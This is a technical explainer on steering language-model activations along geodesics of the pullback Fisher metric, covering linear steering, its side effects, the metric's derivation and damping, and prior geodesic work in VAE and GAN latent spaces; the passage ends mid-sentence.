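# Steering language models along geodesics of the metric induced by their outputs

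## What is activation steering, and what would it mean to steer along a geodesic?

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by altering the numbers it computes between reading a text and choosing the next word, without changing its weights or the prompt. Most steering methods shift those numbers in a straight line. In 2026, several research groups asked whether it would be better to measure each small shift by how much it changes the model's output, then follow the path that is shortest, or least disruptive, by that measure.

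### Activations and linear steering

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and a stack of layers then transforms that vector, each layer mixing in information from other tokens in the text (Braun, 2025, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*). The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation, written h. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 entries.

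After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, which make up the next-token distribution. The model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and starts again. Since every token of a reply is picked this way, the next-token distribution is a natural place to look for the effect of changing an activation.

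Linear steering replaces the activation h at a chosen layer with h + αv, where v is a fixed steering vector and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026), for example, steers models toward and away from sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Raj started with 900 prompts, each paired with one sycophantic answer and one that was not. For each prompt, Raj ran the model on both versions, recorded the activation at the answer, and subtracted one activation from the other. The average of the 900 differences gives the direction of v. This method is called Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA). Four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters then answered 24 free-form prompts, and a separate language model graded the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 4. The average score was 2.29 without steering, 1.35 with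 steering away from sycophancy, and 2.77 with steering toward it. Steering toward refusal, however, lowered the refusal score from 2.62 to 2.51 instead of raising it.

The linear representation hypothesis gives a reason to expect activation steering to work. It holds that a model encodes a feature such as sentiment or truthfulness as a direction in activation space, with more of the feature further along. Braun's thesis distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis, in which some features are encoded approximately this way, from a strong form, in which nearly all are. Braun finds plenty of support for the weak form and calls the strong form "almost certainly false" for models of this kind.

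There are other ways to get v. The one that takes the least compute subtracts the activations for a single pair of contrasting prompts. Another trains a probe, a linear classifier that separates activations with the behaviour from activations without it, and uses the probe's weights as v. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which compares 23 steering methods and baselines, also tests vectors that gradient descent learns from example replies, and gates that vary the steering strength from token to token. Instead of adding v, some variants rotate h toward v and keep the length of h fixed. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering*, a 2026 study of seven language models, partly supports this approach. It found that concepts were represented mainly by the angle of the activation, but that its length still mattered for stability.

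### How linear steering fails

Linear steering needs tuning, and the best settings vary by behaviour and model. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 layers at five strengths each, which took 110 runs per behaviour on each model. Ranking the layers by how well the example activations separate along v, then trying only the top three, cut the search to 15 runs and kept a median of 97% of the best available improvement on multiple-choice questions.

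Strength is the harder setting to choose, because steering too strongly damages the model. For each of 56 combinations of model, behaviour and steering direction, Raj looked for the strength that had the largest effect while keeping losses on three standard benchmarks within a set limit. When the limit was one percentage point, the best choice in 32 of the 56 cases was not to steer at all, though Raj notes that some of those cases may reflect the strict statistical test more than real damage. With a limit of three points, nearly every case allowed some steering, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems outside the three benchmarks, fell by 10.24 points on average. The exact size of that average drop is uncertain, because it comes from only 64 questions and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases.

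The same vector also affects different inputs differently. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, applied CAA to Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets. The average effect was positive, but steering made the intended answer less likely relative to its alternative for about a third of the samples. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

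Steering a model toward one behaviour can also change others unintentionally. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models toward one behaviour at a time and scored the replies on 67. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested showed a significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The typical side effect was modest, at 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale, but random vectors moved the scores by only about 0.007. For some pairs, the direction of the side effect depends on which behaviour is steered. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The angle between two steering vectors is the same in either order, so it cannot predict both results. The best similarity measure that Ong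 and colleagues tried explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

Prompting is the baseline for judging activation steering. On two Gemma 2 models, Yang and colleagues found that stronger steering generally caused more side effects. They also found that if an activation method got more of the target concept into the replies than a written steering prompt did, it also caused more side effects overall.

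Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, attribute the brittleness to an assumption behind additive methods that is seldom stated, namely that activation space is flat, so that a step of a given length has an equally large effect in every direction. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, suspect the same assumption. The failures are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. Braun and colleagues explain some of the failures differently. In their data, steering worked worst when the differences between paired examples pointed in many different directions. This suggests that no single v describes the behaviour well, a problem that a better way of measuring steps would not fix.

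### Metrics and geodesics

To say that a space is not flat, one first needs a way of measuring in it. A metric is a rule that gives each small move, at each point, a length. The globe is the familiar case. On a map that plots longitude and latitude on an even grid, a degree of longitude always looks the same size. On the ground it covers 111 km at the equator and about 56 km at latitude 60°. The metric is what converts the map's distances into real ones. For a small move dφ in latitude and dθ in longitude (in radians), on a sphere of radius R,

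length² = R² dφ² + R² cos²φ dθ².

We can write the same rule as a diagonal matrix G with entries R² and R² cos²φ, so that a small move δ has squared length δᵀGδ. G varies from place to place because its second entry depends on φ.

Adding up the lengths of small moves gives the length of a whole path. For a path x(t) that starts at t = 0, ends at t = 1 and has velocity ẋ(t),

L = ∫₀¹ √( ẋ(t)ᵀ G(x(t)) ẋ(t) ) dt.

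A geodesic is a locally shortest path, meaning that every short stretch of it is the shortest route between that stretch's ends. Anchorage and Saint Petersburg both lie near latitude 60° north, about half the world apart in longitude. The straight line between them on the map follows the parallel for nearly 10,000 km. The shortest geodesic passes close to the North Pole and is about 6,500 km long. The rest of that great circle, which passes close to the South Pole, is also a geodesic between the two cities, even though it is much longer.

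In practice people who compute geodesics usually minimise a related quantity, the path energy:

E = ½ ∫₀¹ ẋ(t)ᵀ G(x(t)) ẋ(t) dt.

Length does not depend on how fast one travels each part of the path, and energy does. The two obey L² ≤ 2E, with equality exactly when the speed is constant. So a path of least energy is also a path of least length, with its points evenly spaced, and the formula has no awkward square root. (The "output energy" in Wurgaft and colleagues is something else, a score for how far the outputs along a path stray from those the model produces without intervention.)

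All of this still applies if we replace latitude and longitude with the 4,096 entries of an activation, but we need to choose G. Surveyors can measure distances on the Earth, whereas an activation's entries don't tell us how far apart two activations are. One candidate for G is the pullback Fisher metric, which measures a small move by how much it changes the next-token distribution. Its geodesics differ from the "geodesic" rotations in some steering methods, which follow a great circle at fixed activation length. The designers of those methods chose the sphere without using the model's output.

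### KL divergence and Hellinger distance

A metric based on outputs needs a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Suppose the next token can only be "yes" or "no". Without steering each has probability 0.5, and with steering the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old distribution p and the new distribution q is

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ),

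which here is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Swapping p and q gives 0.37, so KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense.

KL divergence does capture something that subtraction misses. Raising "yes" from 0.50 to 0.59 gives a KL divergence of 0.016. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.99, the same nine percentage points, gives 0.144, almost nine times as much, because "no" has become ten times rarer. As with degrees of longitude, steps that are equal on paper can cover different distances on the ground. For very small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so it can serve as a squared length.

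Hellinger distance is symmetric and runs from 0 to 1. Taking the square root of every probability turns each distribution into a point, and the Hellinger distance is the straight-line distance between the two points divided by √2. In the example the points are (0.707, 0.707) and (0.949, 0.316), and the distance is 0.325. Since the probabilities in a distribution add up to one, the points lie on a circle of radius one, or on a sphere when there are more than two outcomes. The straight line between them passes through the inside of the sphere. Adding up many small Hellinger distances instead measures the route along the surface, as Wurgaft and colleagues do for their paths through output space. In the example the surface route is 0.328.

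### A step toward a goal and a path between endpoints

"Steering along the metric" can refer to either of two problems, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

Wang and colleagues begin with one activation and a goal, such as making "runs" more likely relative to "run". Many small moves would raise the odds by a given amount, and they choose the one that disturbs the output least. They then recompute the metric at the new activation and step again, until the odds reach the target. They don't specify the final activation beforehand. On the globe, this is like looking for the shortest way to get five degrees further north, with no particular city as the destination.

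Wurgaft and colleagues ask Llama 3.1 8B questions such as what day comes four days after Monday, and average the activations over all questions that share an answer. This gives one typical activation for each day of the week. They then need a path from one activation to another, such as from Tuesday's to Friday's, and the model's outputs along the path matter as well as its output at the end. Their own method, manifold steering, follows a curve fitted to activations that the model produces without intervention.

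Under a flat metric, where G is the identity matrix everywhere, the solution to both problems is to move in a straight line. The geodesic from h₀ to h₁ is (1 − t)h₀ + th₁, which adds a growing multiple of the fixed vector h₁ − h₀ to h₀. The shortest small step that makes a given amount of progress toward a goal follows the goal's gradient, so the result also has the form h + αv. CAA and similar methods estimate v from examples instead of computing a gradient, but Wang and colleagues point out that they rely on the same flat metric.

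When G varies, the two problems can have different solutions. A series of steps that are each the shortest under G need not trace a geodesic, because each step is chosen without regard to later ones, and the series stops wherever it first meets the goal. To compute a geodesic, we have to choose its endpoint in advance and know that this endpoint produces the behaviour we want. An average activation over questions works as the endpoint for weekdays, but it is much less clear which activation to use for "be less sycophantic".

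## How does a model's output distribution define a metric on its activations?

The pullback Fisher metric measures a small change to an activation by the KL divergence between the model's next-token distributions before and after the change. *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, a 2026 conference paper, motivates this measure with the general principle that the geometry of a model's activations should reflect how the model uses them to produce behaviour.

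For small nudges, the divergence has a simple formula. It is easiest to derive at the last layer, where only the softmax function is needed to turn the activation into probabilities.

### The metric at the last layer

Let z be the last layer's activation, after any final normalisation. For each token a in its vocabulary the model has a vector w_a with as many entries as z. These vectors are the rows of the unembedding matrix. The logit of token a is the dot product w_a·z (some models add a constant, which makes no difference here), and softmax gives

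p_a = exp(w_a·z) / Σ_b exp(w_b·z).

Taking logarithms, ln p_a = w_a·z − A(z), where A(z) is the logarithm of the sum in the denominator. Now move z by a small amount Δ and call the new distribution q. KL divergence is the average of ln p_a − ln q_a over tokens drawn from p, which comes to

KL(p‖q) = A(z + Δ) − A(z) − w̄·Δ,

where w̄ = Σ_a p_a w_a is the average unembedding row under the current prediction. The gradient of A at z is exactly w̄, so when we expand A(z + Δ) the first-order terms cancel. The second derivatives remain:

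KL(p‖q) ≈ ½ ΔᵀHΔ, with H = Σ_a p_a (w_a − w̄)(w_a − w̄)ᵀ.

The error shrinks as the cube of the step's length. H is the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows, with each row weighted by its token's current probability. It is also the Fisher information of the next-token distribution with respect to z.

Moving z by Δ changes the logit of token a by w_a·Δ, and ΔᵀHΔ is the variance of those changes under the model's output distribution. The variance is zero when every logit rises by the same amount, a change that softmax cancels out. It is large when the move raises the logits of some likely tokens relative to those of other likely tokens.

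### An example with three tokens

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, with unembedding rows (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and that z = (0, 0), which makes all three equally likely. The average row is (2/3, 1/3), and the covariance is

H = [[8/9, −2/9], [−2/9, 2/9]].

A step of length s along the first axis changes the output distribution by a KL divergence of about ½ × 8/9 × s², or 0.444s² nats. A step of the same length along the second axis changes it by about 0.111s² nats, a quarter as much. The approximation is good for small steps. For a step of 0.1 along the first axis, the predicted divergence is 0.00444 nats and the true value is 0.00454. For a step of 1, the prediction is 0.444 and the true value is 0.474.

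The direction that changes the output distribution least is roughly (0.29, 0.96), which lies along neither axis. A step in this direction raises the first two logits together, so the KL divergence is only about 0.077 times the squared step length. The eigenvalues of H, 0.956 and 0.155, are the squared lengths under the metric of unit steps in the directions that change the output distribution most and least.

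H also depends on z. At z = (2.29, 0), the first token has a probability of 98% and the other two have 1% each. The same steps along the two axes now change the output distribution by only 0.039 and 0.005 nats per unit squared, because when one token has nearly all the probability, a small change in the logits barely affects the distribution.

### Carrying the metric back to an earlier layer

People usually steer in the middle of the network. The remaining layers compute z as some smooth function of the chosen activation h, with the rest of the text held fixed. The Jacobian J of that function describes how a small move δ at h changes z: to first order, by Jδ. Substituting Jδ for Δ gives

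KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ.

This is the pullback Fisher metric. Wang and colleagues use it to steer at intermediate layers, as does Picozzi (2026) in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*. Each layer has its own G. A small move at one layer has the same length, measured with that layer's G, as the change it causes at any later layer, measured with the later layer's G.

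Picozzi tested the formula on 11 models from six families, with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters, by making small moves in the activations a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each network. Across 99 tests, the ratio of measured KL divergence to the predicted ½δᵀGδ had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. The prediction used only the metric at the starting point and had no constant to tune. The formula therefore works for small moves in real networks, but these tests don't show how quickly it fails for larger ones.

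### Two equivalent forms

We can get the same metric from Hellinger distance, which treats each distribution as a point on a sphere whose coordinates are the square roots of its probabilities. A small change Δp_a in a probability changes its square root by about Δp_a/(2√p_a), so the squared straight-line distance between the old and new points is about ¼ Σ_a (Δp_a)²/p_a, or ¼ δᵀGδ. The squared Hellinger distance is half of this, and KL divergence is about ½ δᵀGδ, so KL divergence is about four times the squared Hellinger distance. For example, when a yes/no model's probability of "yes" rises from 0.50 to 0.59, four times the squared Hellinger distance is 0.0164 and the KL divergence is 0.0165.

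The length of a path under G is therefore twice the length of the curve that the model's outputs trace on the sphere. Picozzi keeps this factor of two, but *Pulling back information geometry* (Arvanitidis, González-Duque and colleagues, 2022), which builds this kind of metric for generative models, omits it. A constant factor does not change which path is shortest.

A geodesic between two output distributions can't be shorter than the great-circle arc between them on the sphere. In the three-token example, a path of activations can follow that arc, because every distribution with three positive probabilities comes from some z. Llama 3.1 8B has about 128,000 tokens but only 4,096 entries in each activation, so the distributions it can produce form a surface of at most 4,096 dimensions within a sphere of about 128,000. The geodesic has to stay on that surface, and it is longer than the arc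 because the arc generally leaves it.

The other form comes from optimisation. Models learn by reducing a loss, −ln p_y, where y is the token that actually comes next. The second derivatives of this loss with respect to h are the sum of G and a term that depends on how the later layers curve. The Gauss–Newton matrix, which some training methods use in place of the full second derivatives, drops the second term. Wang and colleagues show that for a softmax output this matrix equals G whichever token y is. If we average over tokens drawn from the model's own prediction, the dropped term averages to zero, so G is also the average curvature of the loss. This is useful because optimisation researchers already have ways to multiply a vector by such a matrix without writing the matrix out.

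### What happens when we stretch a coordinate

Suppose someone rebuilds the three-token model so that it stores the first entry of its activation at twice the old size, and the next computation halves it again. Every output stays the same. In the new coordinates the metric is

G′ = [[2/9, −1/9], [−1/9, 2/9]],

so unit steps along the two axes now cost the same, 0.111 nats. The metric's entries have changed, but the cost of any particular move has not. The move we used to write as (1, 0) is now (2, 0), and it costs ½ × 4 × 2/9 = 0.444 nats, exactly as before. For any invertible matrix M that changes h to Mh, the rule is that G becomes M⁻ᵀGM⁻¹.

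Linear steering, by contrast, depends on the coordinates in which the model stores its activations. Suppose the goal is to increase z₁ + z₂. In the original coordinates, the gradient of the goal is (1, 1), and the shortest Euclidean step that achieves a given increase follows it. In the stretched coordinates, the gradient is (½, 1). A step in that direction translates back to (¼, 1), which is a different direction even though the model behaves identically. Stretching an axis keeps straight lines straight, but it changes which one is the most direct route to the goal.

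### Chentsov's theorem

Other ways of measuring output changes, carried back through J, would give the same invariance to stretching. The case for the Fisher metric in particular rests on a theorem by the mathematician N. N. Chentsov.

Suppose the yes/no model now flips a fair coin whenever it picks "yes" to decide between printing "yes" and "Yes". The coin adds no information about the model, so a sensible measure of distance between two of its output distributions should not change. When the total probability of the two spellings rises from 0.50 to 0.59, the KL divergence is 0.0165 nats with or without the coin, but the sum of squared differences in probability drops from 0.0162 to 0.0122 when the coin is added. Chentsov proved that the Fisher metric is the only metric, up to a constant factor, that stays the same under every such splitting of outcomes.

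Picozzi sketches the proof, which starts with uniform distributions. When all outcomes are equally likely, they are interchangeable, so a small change in the probability of any one must count the same. Other distributions can be reduced to this case by splitting outcomes. For example, if two outcomes have probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, splitting the first in half gives three equally likely outcomes, so the metric at the original distribution follows from the metric at the uniform one. This works whenever the probabilities are rational, and continuity extends the result to all other distributions.

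*The uniqueness of the Fisher metric as information metric* (2013) notes that Chentsov defined the metric only for distributions that give every outcome a positive probability, which softmax always does. A more relevant limit, raised in *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families* (2017), is that some versions of the theorem require a metric that works for all models at once, and leave open whether an individual model might have another natural metric of its own. A softmax output with fixed unembedding rows is an exponential family, and the 2017 paper considers the usual invariance requirement arguably too strong for such families.

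I think the larger limitation for steering is that the theorem concerns probabilities and has no place for what the tokens mean.

If "London" and "banana" are equally unlikely, moving 1% of probability from "Paris" to either one is the same distance under the metric. Picozzi notes that distinguishing the two changes would require an additional measure of distance between tokens.

The theorem also doesn't determine which layer, token position or set of outcomes to use. An activation early in the text affects the next-token distribution only through attention, so its metric differs from that of an activation at the last position. Applying the Fisher metric to the distribution over the next ten tokens would give another G. The choice of outcomes matters even in the three-token example. If we merge the second and third tokens into a single outcome, a step along the first axis still changes the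 output distribution by 0.444 nats per unit squared, because it doesn't change the ratio between the merged tokens' probabilities. A step along the second axis mostly shifts probability between those two tokens, so the change it produces falls from 0.111 to 0.028.

The choice between reasonable metrics on distributions may not matter much. Picozzi ranked pairs of texts by how much a model's next-token distributions for them differ, and measured how well the rankings from different models agreed. The average agreement was 0.952 with the Fisher metric, 0.947 and 0.935 with two other standard measures, and 0.892 with plain differences in probability. This is only indirect evidence for steering, since it compares outputs for different texts and not the effects of small changes to activations.

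### How uneven the metric is in real models

If G were a multiple of the identity, small steps of equal length would change the output distribution equally in every direction, and straight-line distance would be good enough. Wang and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model whose activations have 768 entries, the gap between G and the nearest multiple of the identity was 97.8% to 99.6% of the size of G, depending on the layer. The corresponding gap for H in the three-token example is 58%.

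Those percentages are less dramatic than they sound, because in 768 dimensions a metric that gave equal weight to a tenth of the directions and none to the rest would already give a figure of 95%. Effective rank is more informative. It is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues, after dividing them by their total, and it roughly counts the directions that matter. It equals the number of dimensions when all eigenvalues are equal, and 1 when only one is above zero. In the three-token example it is 1.5 out of 2. The table gives the medians that Wang and colleagues report, along with the condition number, which is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest positive one.

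| Model (entries per activation) | Layer | Effective rank | Share of entries | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (768) | 3 | 18.2 | 2.4% | 95 million |
| | 6 | 28.6 | 3.7% | 71 million |
| | 9 | 116.5 | 15.2% | 50 million |
| | 11 | 131.0 | 17.1% | 49 million |
| Llama-3-8B (4,096) | 8 | 4.3 | 0.10% | 12,000 |
| | 16 | 5.6 | 0.14% | 4,000 |
| | 24 | 4.5 | 0.11% | 3,900 |
| Qwen3-8B (4,096) | 6 | 3.2 | 0.08% | 120,000 |
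| | 18 | 4.5 | 0.11% | 18,000 |
| | 27 | 6.1 | 0.15% | 2,900 |

The GPT-2 figures are hard to compare with those for the two larger models because only the GPT-2 figures come from the full set of eigenvalues. Wang and colleagues approximated G on the larger models with 50 directions and the 1,000 most likely tokens, so the effective rank could not have exceeded 50, or 1.2% of the entries. They also picked texts where the three most likely next tokens were all forms of the verbs under study and together held at least 70% of the probability. When a few tokens hold most of the probability, H has few important directions in any model. The values of 3 to 6 are far enough below 50 to suggest real concentration, but they may overstate it for ordinary text.

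In GPT-2 Small, the metric is most uneven at the early layers. Each layer stretches some directions more than others, and these distortions can multiply as we carry the metric back through the network. They don't have to, since the theory gives only an upper limit on the condition number, and in Llama-3-8B the effective rank is lower at layers 8 and 24 than at layer 16.

At the last layer, Picozzi found that the eigenvalues of H fall roughly in inverse proportion to their rank, so the tenth is about a fifth of the second. This holds from rank 2 to rank 80 in models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and beyond rank 80 the eigenvalues fall faster. The pattern seems to come from language, because a next-token distribution has a few likely tokens and a long tail of unlikely ones. The eigenvalues of H add up to Σ_a p_a‖w_a − w̄‖², which has one term per token, and when Picozzi sorted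 these terms by size, they fell at nearly the same rate as the eigenvalues. G need not follow the same pattern at earlier layers, because pulling H back through J changes the eigenvalues.

### Free directions and damping

Some changes to an activation don't affect the next-token distribution, so their length under G is zero. In GPT-2, for example, the final normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and rescales the result to a standard size. Just before that step, adding the same number to every entry has no effect on the output, and neither does scaling up the entries' deviations from their mean. Wang and colleagues show that these zero-length directions don't accumulate from later layers to earlier ones. Each block adds its result to its input, so a change that the block's normalisation removes still reaches the next block through the input.

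Strictly speaking, a metric must give every move a positive length. Arvanitidis and colleagues assume that this holds for their generative models, so that every small move changes the output distribution. In language models, some moves leave the output distribution unchanged, so geodesics are not unique, because a path can include these moves without getting longer. Such moves can still affect later tokens, because the model can attend to the altered activation when it computes them, and G for the next token does not include those effects.

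Directions that don't affect the output also leave G without an inverse, which is needed to find the least disruptive step toward a goal. Directions that hardly affect the output cause a similar problem, because inverting G divides by its eigenvalues. On GPT-2 Small, the smallest eigenvalues are about 50 million times smaller than the largest, which is close to the limit of 32-bit arithmetic. Tiny errors in G can then produce huge steps in these directions. Picozzi calculated steering directions for two small models in both 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, and the cosine between the two results was only 0.056 to 0.542, where 1 would mean that they agreed.

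The usual remedy is damping, which replaces G with G + αI for a small positive α. This adds α times the squared straight-line length to the squared length of every move, so every move has a positive length. Lengths along directions with eigenvalues well above α hardly change. Along directions with eigenvalues well below α, moves of equal straight-line length all have about the same length under the damped metric. If α is very large, the metric is nearly flat again. Wang and colleagues set α to the median positive eigenvalue of G, while Picozzi typically uses 1% of the largest.

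Damping with the identity makes the metric depend on the coordinates again. With α = 0.1 in the three-token example, a unit move along the first axis measures 0.494 nats under the damped metric. After we double the scale of that axis, the same move measures 0.644 nats, because its straight-line length has doubled. Both papers tie α to the eigenvalues, but this removes the dependence only when we rescale all the entries by the same factor.

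Picozzi tested how much this matters by applying random linear changes of coordinates to the last-layer activations of Pythia-410M, an open research model, on 12 prompts, calculating a damped steering direction in each set of new coordinates, and translating it back. When Picozzi used a fresh identity matrix in the new coordinates, the result typically differed from the original direction by 1.23 times the original's length. When Picozzi transformed the identity matrix along with G, the two directions matched to about twelve decimal places.

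Transforming the identity matrix keeps the calculation consistent but gives no reason to prefer the original coordinates. A more principled option is to damp with a matrix R that has its own meaning, such as G averaged over many prompts or the inverse covariance of the model's activations. Both transform correctly when the coordinates change. The two choices lead to different steps, mostly in directions where G is close to zero and R makes up nearly all of the damped metric.

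## What did geodesics achieve in the latent spaces of image and other generative models?

Researchers had computed geodesics in image generators by 2017, nine years before the work on steering language models. The mathematics is nearly the same, and the results are easier to judge because people can look at the pictures along a path. The gains depended heavily on the model and the task. Geodesic distances sorted handwritten digits much better than straight-line distances did, but geodesics between photographs of faces looked almost the same as straight lines.

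### Latent spaces and their arbitrary coordinates

These image generators use a network called the decoder to turn a short vector z into a picture. The space of all vectors z is called the latent space. A variational autoencoder (VAE) also has an encoder, which maps each training picture to a latent point. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and pushes the latent points towards a standard normal distribution. A generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder. Its decoder is trained against a classifier, which is itself trained to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. In the comparison with language models, z corresponds to the activation h, and the decoder to the layers after h.

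Training determines which pictures the model produces, but not where they sit in the latent space. We can bend the latent space with any smooth, invertible map that preserves the normal distribution, and have the decoder undo the bending first. The new model generates the same pictures with the same probabilities, but the distances between its latent points are different. Stretching one coordinate of the three-token model was a simple case of this.

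In *Geometric Autoencoders*, Nazari, Damrich and Hamprecht (2023) trained an autoencoder to compress points on the Earth's surface into two latent coordinates. In the resulting map, North America and South America each looked bigger than Eurasia and Africa combined. The reconstruction was still accurate because the decoder shrank the Americas back down.

Chen, Klushyn and colleagues (2017) point out in *Metrics for Deep Generative Models* that VAE and GAN training fills the latent space densely even when the data have large empty regions. Two neighbouring latent points may therefore decode to pictures with nothing realistic between them.

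### The metric of a decoder

For a deterministic decoder f with Jacobian J, the metric that measures the squared change in the picture, summed over all pixels, is

G = JᵀJ.

This is the pullback Fisher metric with H replaced by the identity matrix. It treats an equal change in any pixel as equally important.

Shao, Kumar and Fletcher (2017), in *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models*, tested their methods on a saddle-shaped surface, which we can write as a decoder with two inputs and three outputs:

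f(z) = (z₁, z₂, z₁² − z₂²).

Its metric is

G = [[1 + 4z₁², −4z₁z₂], [−4z₁z₂, 1 + 4z₂²]].

G is the identity at the origin. At (−3, −3) its eigenvalues are 1 and 73, so a small step along the diagonal towards the origin keeps its ordinary length, while a small step at right angles to the diagonal has 8.5 times its ordinary length.

The straight latent line from (−3, −3) to (3, −3) drops into a valley nine units deep and climbs out again, so its length on the surface is 19.5. A detour through the origin, along two diagonals, stays at height zero and is only 8.5 long. This detour is longer than the straight line in the latent space, 8.5 against 6, but 56% shorter on the surface. The geodesic rounds off the corner at the origin and is slightly shorter still.

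Shao and colleagues trained a VAE on 50,000 points from this surface and looked for the geodesic between the same two endpoints. The path they found was about 35% shorter than the one traced by the straight latent line. Their figure differs from the one above because the VAE learned its own latent coordinates and only an approximation of the surface.

### Why the decoder has to be uncertain away from the data

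A metric based only on how fast the decoder's output changes doesn't account for where on the output surface the data lie, so its geodesics can cross regions with no data. Suppose the training points form a ring of radius 1 in the plane, and the decoder returns its two latent coordinates unchanged. The geodesic between opposite points of the ring is then the diameter, which has length 2 and runs through the empty middle, while the route around the ring has length 3.14.

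Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017), in *Latent Space Oddity*, found a remedy in the other half of a VAE's output. For each pixel, the decoder predicts a mean μ and a spread σ, and a generated picture is

x = μ(z) + σ(z) ⊙ ε,

where ε is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1 in each pixel, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The Jacobian of x is J_μ + diag(ε)J_σ, which depends on the noise. When we average JᵀJ over the noise, the cross terms vanish because ε averages to zero, and the squared terms survive because ε² averages to one. The expected metric is

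G = J_μᵀJ_μ + J_σᵀJ_σ.

The second term adds length wherever the predicted spread changes. In the ring example, if the spread of both outputs rises evenly from 0 on the ring to 1 at the centre, the diameter now has a length of 3.46, more than the route round the ring. The geodesic has a length of 2.73 and passes the centre at a distance of 0.62. A spread that rises more steeply near the ring would push the geodesic closer to the data.

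The term measures changes in the spread, so even a large spread adds nothing to a path's length where it is constant. The term lengthens a path where it enters an uncertain region and again where it leaves. Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg therefore describe a "wall" around the data.

Ordinary VAEs do not build such walls reliably. The network that predicts σ trains only where there are data, and elsewhere its predictions may be high or low. When the researchers informally surveyed public VAE code, they found that many implementations simply set the spread to one everywhere, which removes the second term altogether. Their fix was to predict the precision, 1/σ², with a sum of bumps centred on clusters of latent points:

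1/σ²(z) = W v(z) + ζ, with v_k(z) = exp(−λ_k‖z − c_k‖²).

The weights W are positive and ζ is a tiny constant. Far from every centre c_k, the bumps fade, so the precision approaches zero and the spread becomes large. The wall comes from this design, which the researchers added to the decoder to make the geometry follow the data.

### From distances between pictures to distances between distributions

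Many outputs, such as text tokens and yes/no answers, lack the natural notion of difference that pixel values have. Decoders for these outputs return probabilities, so in *Pulling back information geometry*, Arvanitidis and colleagues treat the decoder as a map from latent points to probability distributions. This gives the pullback Fisher metric, also known as the Fisher–Rao metric. The method works for any decoder whose KL divergence we can differentiate, including one with categorical outputs. A language model's next-token distribution is categorical, so this is the closest precedent for steering.

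Their demonstrations were mostly visual. One VAE was trained on a recording of a person walking. A straight line between two latent points crossed a region without data and produced an implausible motion, while the geodesic produced plausible poses throughout. Another VAE modelled which of 60 popular films a person had watched. Points along the geodesic decoded to preferences similar to those of their neighbours, but the straight line passed through points that decoded to no specific preferences.

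Arvanitidis and colleagues also trained four VAEs on images of the handwritten digit 1 to compare the older metric with the Fisher metric, each with and without a correction that makes uncertainty high far from the data. The two metrics did about equally well. The correction made much more difference, and the researchers name well-calibrated uncertainty as the largest practical hurdle for their method.

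Categorical outputs make this harder. When the output was a set of yes/no probabilities, some of their paths failed to converge. They suspect that the correction was too weak, because it marks empty regions with probabilities of 0.5, and ordinary predictions can also be close to 0.5. The geometry supports this explanation. On the circle of square-root probabilities, the shortest route from a confident "no" to a confident "yes" passes through 0.5, so when an output has to flip, the correction adds no length to the path.

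With more than two classes, passing through complete uncertainty makes a path moderately longer. For ten classes, on the sphere of square-root probabilities, moving directly from one confident prediction to another covers an arc of 1.57. Passing through complete uncertainty, where all ten classes are equally likely, takes 2.50, and passing through a third confident prediction takes 3.14. A path through a region where the model is uncertain can therefore be shorter than one through a sensible intermediate class.

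Language models may have no barrier that keeps geodesics near normal activations, because nobody trains them to return uncertain predictions for activations they never normally produce. Even where such a barrier exists, the metric on a single next-token distribution limits how much length it can add to a path.

### How to compute a geodesic

A geodesic satisfies a differential equation that says how its velocity must turn as the metric changes:

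d²γⁱ/dt² = −Σ_{j,k} Γⁱ_{jk} (dγʲ/dt)(dγᵏ/dt),

where γⁱ is the i-th coordinate of the path and the Christoffel symbols are

Γⁱ_{jk} = ½ Σ_l (G⁻¹)_{il} (∂G_{lj}/∂z_k + ∂G_{lk}/∂z_j − ∂G_{jk}/∂z_l).

If G is the same everywhere, its derivatives are zero, so the velocity never changes and the geodesic is a straight line. This is true even when G makes a step in some directions thousands of times longer than the same step in others.

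We can follow the equation forward step by step from a starting point and a velocity. Joining two fixed endpoints is harder because we don't know the starting velocity. Both require the inverse of G and the derivatives of G, and therefore second derivatives of the decoder.

Most people avoid it. Shao and colleagues instead place points z₀, z₁, …, z_T along the straight line between the endpoints, fix the two ends, and move the others to reduce the energy

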